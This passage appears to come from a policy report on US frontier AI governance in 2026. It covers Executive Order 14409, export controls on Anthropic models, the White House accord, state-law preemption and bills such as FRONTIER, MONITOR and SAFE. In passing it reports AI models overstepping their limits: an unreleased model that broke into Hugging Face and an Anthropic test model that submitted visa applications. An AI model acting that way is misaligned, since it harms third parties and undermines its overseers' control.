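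Amodei's November principles count against the simplest version of the capture argument, because a waiting period and a power to block training would burden Anthropic at least as much as its rivals. But an essay commits a company to less than a lobbying position does. By late November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Bullock had become much more critical. He wrote that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, its own draft. He left out three chip export bills that Amodei backs, though those mainly restrict China. Bullock suggested writing the strong federal bill that the November essay describes, then letting Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicted that the company would go on opposing strong safety laws in practice, but said he would love to be wrong.

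## What the White House did without Congress

While Anthropic and OpenAI were drafting laws for Congress, the White House was already influencing when they could release their models. Congress had given the White House no new power to do this, and Trump had come into office promising to keep government out of the industry's way. His change of course in 2026 produced a testing order, a signed accord and a task force, but no lasting rule that a company could be punished for breaking.

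### The turn from deregulation

In July 2025 the White House released a strategy for winning what it called the AI race. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy aimed to speed up innovation, build data centers and promote American AI abroad. Trump signed three orders alongside it, on data center permits, exports and political bias in the models federal agencies buy. The plan also supported better ways of evaluating AI, but mainly to give businesses more confidence in using it. In December Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) reported in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

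The first sign of a change came after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to the model. Anthropic accepted the refusal, although thezvi doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the government had any legal right to object.

Different officials were also in charge by then. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, an architect of the hands-off policy, had stepped back and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. A Treasury secretary can worry about a model that hacks banks without believing that AI needs a regulator, which probably made the change easier for Trump, who still dismissed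 broader warnings about AI.

In late May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of a testing order, then abruptly postponed the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allowed 30, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains.

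### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed the order on June 2. The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and it put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also told them to design a framework under which a developer could do three things if it wished:

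- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government.

Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

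On paper, the order was weaker than the Biden order Trump had revoked, which required companies to report their safety test results. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* still argues that it is a sturdier foundation, because a mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous. The point about tests is fair, but the order gave officials no power to act on the results.

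### How a voluntary system became hard to refuse

Officials soon turned to export controls, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls by letter on June 12, and they covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings to Bessent. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

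OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The evidence is good, though it consists of only a few decisions about two companies.

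Just Security had pointed out that a president cannot lawfully require a licence without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration's methods were harder to challenge because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and the controls on Anthropic rested on existing export law and ended within three weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

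The administration finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret. Leaks reported in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) suggest that it exempts open-source models. De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release and that some tests must stay classified. But she argues that the government could publish the threshold for review, as export rules long did for encryption strength. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

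The government's own experts had little influence on these decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but its findings seem to have made little difference, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November the center had a $10 million budget, no permanent head and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

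### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of controls:

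1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

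The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But Trump called it only "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

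The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

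Michael is to build the system through which companies report breaches and other problems. He had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex", according to Rasser. A company whose chief executive he has insulted might hesitate to report more than it has to.

### What is binding in December

On December 4, Hashim and colleagues reported that the Force had set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also wrote that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The system sounds firmer in both statements than it does in the documents.

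The deadline comes from a White House statement about a December 3 meeting with the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes much of it. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31. The wording is softer for the board committee's first review, which the companies "will aim to" hold by the same date. The companies accepted the Force's deadline, but the statement gives no penalty for missing it. The deadline also applies only to hiring the auditor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that no date exists for finishing an audit.

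No public document requires release approval. The June order disclaims such a requirement, and the framework that might describe the practice is secret. Hashim and colleagues' description fits what happened to GPT-5.6 in June and July, but they mention the current practice only in passing and give no later example.

| Measure | What it requires of agencies | What it requires of companies | Status |
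|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Build classified tests and design a voluntary framework | Nothing | In force, but a president can revoke it |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 12 | Decide on licences | A licence before any foreign person could use the models | Lifted at the end of June |
| Testing framework, August | Secret | Nothing, according to the administration | Still unpublished in mid-October |
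| Accord, September 29 | Nothing | Nothing enforceable | Six signatories |
| Dates agreed on December 3 | Nothing | Nothing enforceable | First date is December 31 |

Of these measures, only the export controls were legally binding on a company, and they no longer apply. However, every company that receives a "voluntary" request knows that the Commerce Department could send another letter.

### Fast to start and easy to undo

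A president can act on AI without a vote in Congress, so he can move fast. The export controls came about a day after Bessent heard from Amazon, while Congress spent the summer producing drafts. The executive branch has some veto points too. Trump shelved the May order, and Axios reported that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over who should lead. But the president could settle such disputes himself, and no one has that authority over the House and Senate.

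Acting without Congress is faster, but it means the White House cannot fine a company for ignoring the accord, require a new competitor to join it, or give CAISI a larger budget. A later president can also drop the whole arrangement as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. A law is much harder to remove, because a repeal has to get past the same veto points that delay a law's passage.

In June, executive action took two models offline worldwide, which no state frontier law could have done. It worked against particular companies at a particular moment, but it has not produced a rule that applies equally to all companies. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, warned in May that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly gives the Republican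 Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework.

### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

Biden's White House had tried voluntary promises three years earlier, and the two agreements have a lot in common.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
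|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, later 16 | 6 companies |
| Outside checks | Experts help test models before release | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Public reporting | What models can and cannot do | Not among the four layers |
| Oversight inside the company | Not a central promise | An internal team and a board committee |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Plans for a law | The White House promised to pursue one | A law may make sense "over time" |

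The accord is better than the 2023 commitments on internal oversight but worse on openness. It gives named parts of a company continuing duties, and since December it has included dates that let outsiders check at least whether companies hire auditors on time. But the auditor reports to a board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The accord also has fewer signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

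The record of the first agreement is mixed. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on safety testing and cybersecurity but a need for more work on public reporting. Companies may have made the same progress without a pledge. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump, and only some said yes. The promises companies kept best were therefore roughly those they had their own reasons to keep, and the same may happen with the accord.

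### Whether voluntary measures help or delay a law

Voluntary measures can relieve pressure for a law by letting politicians claim that they have dealt with the problem. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes that he chose this light approach just as calls for regulation were growing. But the accord can't have stopped a House vote before the election, because Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled one out two weeks earlier. At most it gave Republicans something to tell worried voters in October. The 2023 commitments are also weak evidence that voluntary measures hold off laws. No federal law followed them, but Congress might well have passed nothing anyway.

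The June interventions probably increased demand for a law. They gave people who disagree about AI a shared reason to want published rules. The Center for American Progress called for a statute with judicial review, and Rasser called for a new agency with remedies short of a shutdown. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the administration itself considered an independent regulator modelled on the one for stockbrokers. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a law, since they can plan a product launch around a fixed review period but not around the unpredictable decisions of a few officials.

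The accord has probably improved the chances of a federal audit requirement, though perhaps not of a strict one. State legislators found it easiest to pass rules that matched what leading companies already did. If all six signatories have auditors by January, a federal audit requirement will cost them less than it would have in 2025, when legislators in New York and California dropped their own audit requirements. But the companies will also have chosen the auditors and helped define what an audit covers, and they will have good reason to ask Congress to write that version into law.

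## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Companies that ask Congress for federal safety rules usually also ask it to stop states from demanding more. A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Developers want one national rule and safety advocates have wanted federal standards since 2023, so the two sides could trade preemption for federal standards. Legislators have proposed versions of this trade, with terms that steadily improved for safety advocates, but Congress has not passed any of them.

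### A ban with nothing in return

In 2025 House Republicans put a ban on state AI laws into their budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (Hung, 2026). The ban set no federal safety standards to replace the state laws. In a letter, 260 state lawmakers asked Congress to remove it. They came from all fifty states and included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

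The margin probably exaggerates senators' dislike of preemption, since the idea returned within five months. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). He asked Congress to add a ban to the annual defense bill, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). House members who opposed the ban cited the 99–1 vote in a letter (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The second attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

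Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

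The order still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But the order did not deter Illinois legislators, who passed the strictest state frontier law that same spring. Developers who wanted a dependable national rule still needed Congress to pass one.

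### Audits in exchange for a freeze

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the first preemption proposal to offer substantial safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors to check on them every six months. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years.

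Each sponsor gave something up. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, who had long favoured more oversight, said she decided to support the bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Few others liked the draft. Two technology trade groups backed it, but the AFL-CIO labour federation and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Even NetChoice, an industry group that generally supported the effort, complained about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

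### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, on their own purchases of AI and on how businesses use it. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules.

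The July bar was narrower than the June one but could last much longer. Neither the clause nor the sponsors' summary of the bill mentions the three-year limit, so the bar would apparently remain until Congress repealed it.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. The bill would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law does. She has not published the bill's full text.

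| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal safety rules offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | 10 years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it relies on lawsuits and funding threats | Until a president revokes it | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, for 3 years |
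| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | No text yet | As in July, with more reporting and audits |

### What would happen to an Illinois audit

Illinois requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors. The June draft would probably have suspended that requirement for three years. Illinois could then have enforced it again unless Congress renewed the freeze.

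Under the July bill, Illinois would probably lose the duty for good. The state could argue that an obligation already in its law is not "new", but a court might well reject that argument, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as a target of the clause, along with California's and New York's.

The effect on safety would depend on the company. Suppose a developer of a frontier model earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over the past three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the federal requirement would not apply, because it starts at $1 billion of development spending over three years. Under a ceiling, no government could make this company hire an auditor, whereas the Illinois requirement would presumably survive under a floor.

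The federal rules look stronger for the largest developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending would need a federally licensed auditor to continuously judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Bullock argues that the Illinois system could weaken over time, because companies pay their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards under the Illinois law, but no agency has explicit power to write detailed rules. Companies would also choose their own auditors under the federal bill, but a regulator could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke auditors' licences.

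The Illinois law shows why a floor is hard to write. It covers some companies that the federal bill misses but gives its auditors less support. Someone would have to decide whether that makes it "more protective", and whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. Trahan's summary apparently leaves open who would decide.

The ceiling would matter most for laws that states have not passed yet. The July bill would probably stop California from adopting two of its expert panel's November proposals, compulsory outside testing and incident reports within 48 hours. A state power to order a shutdown is not among the three barred subjects, so it might still be allowed.

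### The case for a deal

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written after the 2025 ban failed and before the midterms, makes the fullest argument for trading preemption for safety rules. It responds to a proposal from the policy writer Dean Ball, whose main offer to the safety side was to turn California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought that was too little, because SB 53 was unlikely to be overridden. He wanted at least light testing before release, or basic regulation of the companies themselves. In return, safety advocates would accept preemption that went somewhat beyond frontier safety.

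Leicht's main reason was that both the industry's allies and safety advocates would eventually have little influence over the debate, because jobs and child safety would come to dominate it as more voters worried about AI. Unions and child safety groups had joined safety advocates to defeat the ban because it threatened the laws each group favoured. Those unions and child safety groups had no similar reason to fight for frontier rules.

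Bullock wants a deal because he thinks only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to regulate frontier AI well. Under SB 53, for example, xAI can comply by publishing a brief, general safety plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such plans. But Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode far more than it replaced. He thought a reasonable compromise would be "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal audit, transparency and reporting rules would replace only state rules of the same kinds.

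Industry's case is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it provides very little evidence of how much overriding three similar frontier laws would save.

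### The case against

A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the June draft's preemption clause. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that they warned the clause could override laws on models trained on child abuse material or copyrighted works, and that companies would "weaponize" it in court against laws it was never meant to cover. Bullock shared part of this worry. He found that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how judges would interpret it.

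The lawmakers overstated their case when they said the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections, since it included audits and reporting rules for the largest developers. But they were right that it would override a broad range of state laws. Trahan's own office listed among them a California law on disclosing training data, for which the federal safety rules had no obvious substitute.

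Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed any federal ceiling on state AI laws. He called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that states had protected people from technology companies while Congress was stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Steinhauser's condition would allow a deal with stronger protections, while Carson's argument leaves much less room for one.

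The best reason to distrust a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that AI develops quickly. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill the White House opposed, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Congress wrote a weak audit rule and new dangers appeared a year later, states could not fill the gap, and Congress seldom revises its laws quickly. Still, Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is close to how the July bill divides responsibility.

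### What moved the terms

The 2025 vote showed that supporters of preemption would have to offer something in return for overriding state AI laws. Mythos then led Trahan to join the negotiations, which gave Obernolte a Democratic partner and led to the inclusion of audits in the draft.

Organised opposition best explains the narrower clause in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and helped collect thousands of signatures there. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, then endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office has an interest in presenting the narrower clause as a success, but the group did change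 its position. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* acknowledged the improvements but still objected to the clause.

The election is the most likely cause of the move to a floor, which Trahan announced 16 days after Democrats won the House. From January, she would need Democratic leaders rather than Republican ones to bring a bill to a vote. Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, had already said he would reject a ceiling. The summer's incidents and the September warnings may also have made Democrats more demanding, and their effects can't be cleanly separated from the election's.

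Leicht had warned safety advocates that they would lose influence if they waited for the midterms. On preemption, waiting got them a better offer than the one he recommended, but no law. He had also warned that a bill from one party would probably fail in the Senate.

### Whether a floor costs votes

A federal floor gives companies very little. A developer that operates nationwide would still have to comply with the strictest state's law as well as the federal one, and would be exempt only from state laws that demand less than the federal law. Trahan's revision therefore removes most of what Obernolte gained from the bargain. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

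Losing Obernolte would matter because the bill would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants a single national standard, could veto it. Some Democrats also care about uniformity. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

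Other Republicans may be easier to persuade. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. That is much closer to setting a floor for state laws than to banning them. Many Republican state lawmakers also oppose broad preemption. But a Republican who defends state laws may not want new federal ones, so these examples don't show that four Republican senators would vote for Trahan's revision.

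Industry's position is less fixed than the demand for one rulebook suggests. Amodei now accepts most state frontier laws. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on December 1 that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". On the same panel, Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add their own. That could narrow the practical difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling, but it would also make the federal rules stricter, and companies might object to that instead. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law Congress passed would be comprehensive.

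## The frontier AI bills in Congress and their obstacles

Preemption is only one of the terms Congress would have to settle in a frontier AI law. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but only a few deal with dangerous frontier models. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious ones: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

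The table lists these three and the other main proposals, in rough order of appearance.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers submit models for government testing before release | Energy Department runs the tests that must come before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Department of Homeland Security |
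| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Work on advanced AI stops until regulators set safety rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the ban itself |
| Catastrophic-risk bill, in draft in September 2026 | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Rules on dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons | No public text by mid-September |
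| FRONTIER Act, revised summary, November 2026 | Trahan (D) | As in July, with more reporting, and audits of AI that helps build AI | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Approval before release | The new Commerce regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Binding safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |

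### Approval, standards and audits

The MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023. Private evaluators called independent verification organizations would do the testing. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026).

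Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use would cover unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have a much clearer claim to damages.

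SAFE is also the first of these bills to directly address the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. This would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research.

SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who described a modest bill when the sponsors released an outline on November 19. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should "show they've done their homework" and that Utah would keep room for its own safeguards. Her statement mentions neither pacing nor liability. She may support both, but a Republican who joined later could more easily defend the bill as she described it than as Hashim and colleagues describe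 it.

The FRONTIER Act would require less because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would set minimum requirements for what a safety plan covers, each company would write its own plan, and an auditor would check whether the company followed it. Auditors would also judge the safeguards, but only at the very largest developers. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the test in the July bill is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could use that test to justify a lot of danger, and the auditor weighing the benefits against the risk would be a private organization that the developer had hired.

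In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and other advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter setting out their minimum conditions (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The July version of FRONTIER included only the audits. Trahan's revision adds the floor, and SAFE appears to meet all three conditions.

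However, more people had signed on to the weaker version. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Capitol Releases quotes praise from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, and from the Alliance for a Better Future. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the revision.

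### Emergency powers

The July FRONTIER bill has the most carefully worked-out procedure for stopping a model. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

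Anthropic's October draft would have required a judge's order before the government could restrict a model. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Department act immediately and defend its decision afterwards, which is a large advantage if a model is already spreading. But it would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could probably no longer use an export-control letter to take a model offline on those grounds, as it did with Anthropic in June.

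The AI Kill Switch Act would give its shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before using it. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The fines would be the heaviest in any of these bills, at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The Kill Switch Act's coverage is oddly narrow. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Act covers a system only if training it took over $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model in its first months, when its behaviour is least understood, unless regulators treated it as a new version of an existing system. Lieu could fix this by measuring the company's revenue instead of the system's, as the state laws do.

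The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which already runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Every developer above a computing threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. When they introduced the bill in 2025, mandatory testing before release went well beyond what their parties' leaders were proposing, but SAFE and MONITOR now go at least as far.

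The strictest proposal, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the government could break up companies that violated the law and imprison their executives for decades. The sponsors define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", as quoted by WLRN. Courts would have to decide which human abilities count and how closely a model must match them. Today's models already beat most people at many tasks, so a broad reading might ban products now on sale.

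Some bills would require little of companies and would mainly help the government learn more. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced by Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors. If a stricter bill stalls, its sponsors could fall back on these.

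### One draft and eight committees

The FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can lose a year without anyone voting it down. It began as part of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which also covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes. Each House committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects and can delay the bills it receives. Saxena reports that the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight committees.

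Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into eleven bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, and put the frontier safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that they took only seven weeks to get from the draft to an introduced bill, which is fast for Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bills it received in July. (Saxena says in one place that all eleven cleared that committee and in another that only those assigned to it did. The second is likelier, given how many subjects the draft covered.)

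Splitting the draft also made the contested part harder to pass, because it was no longer bundled with popular parts such as research money. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November, and then to recombine the pieces with his colleagues for a floor vote in December. That plan required him and Trahan to agree on a text, and by late November they no longer did.

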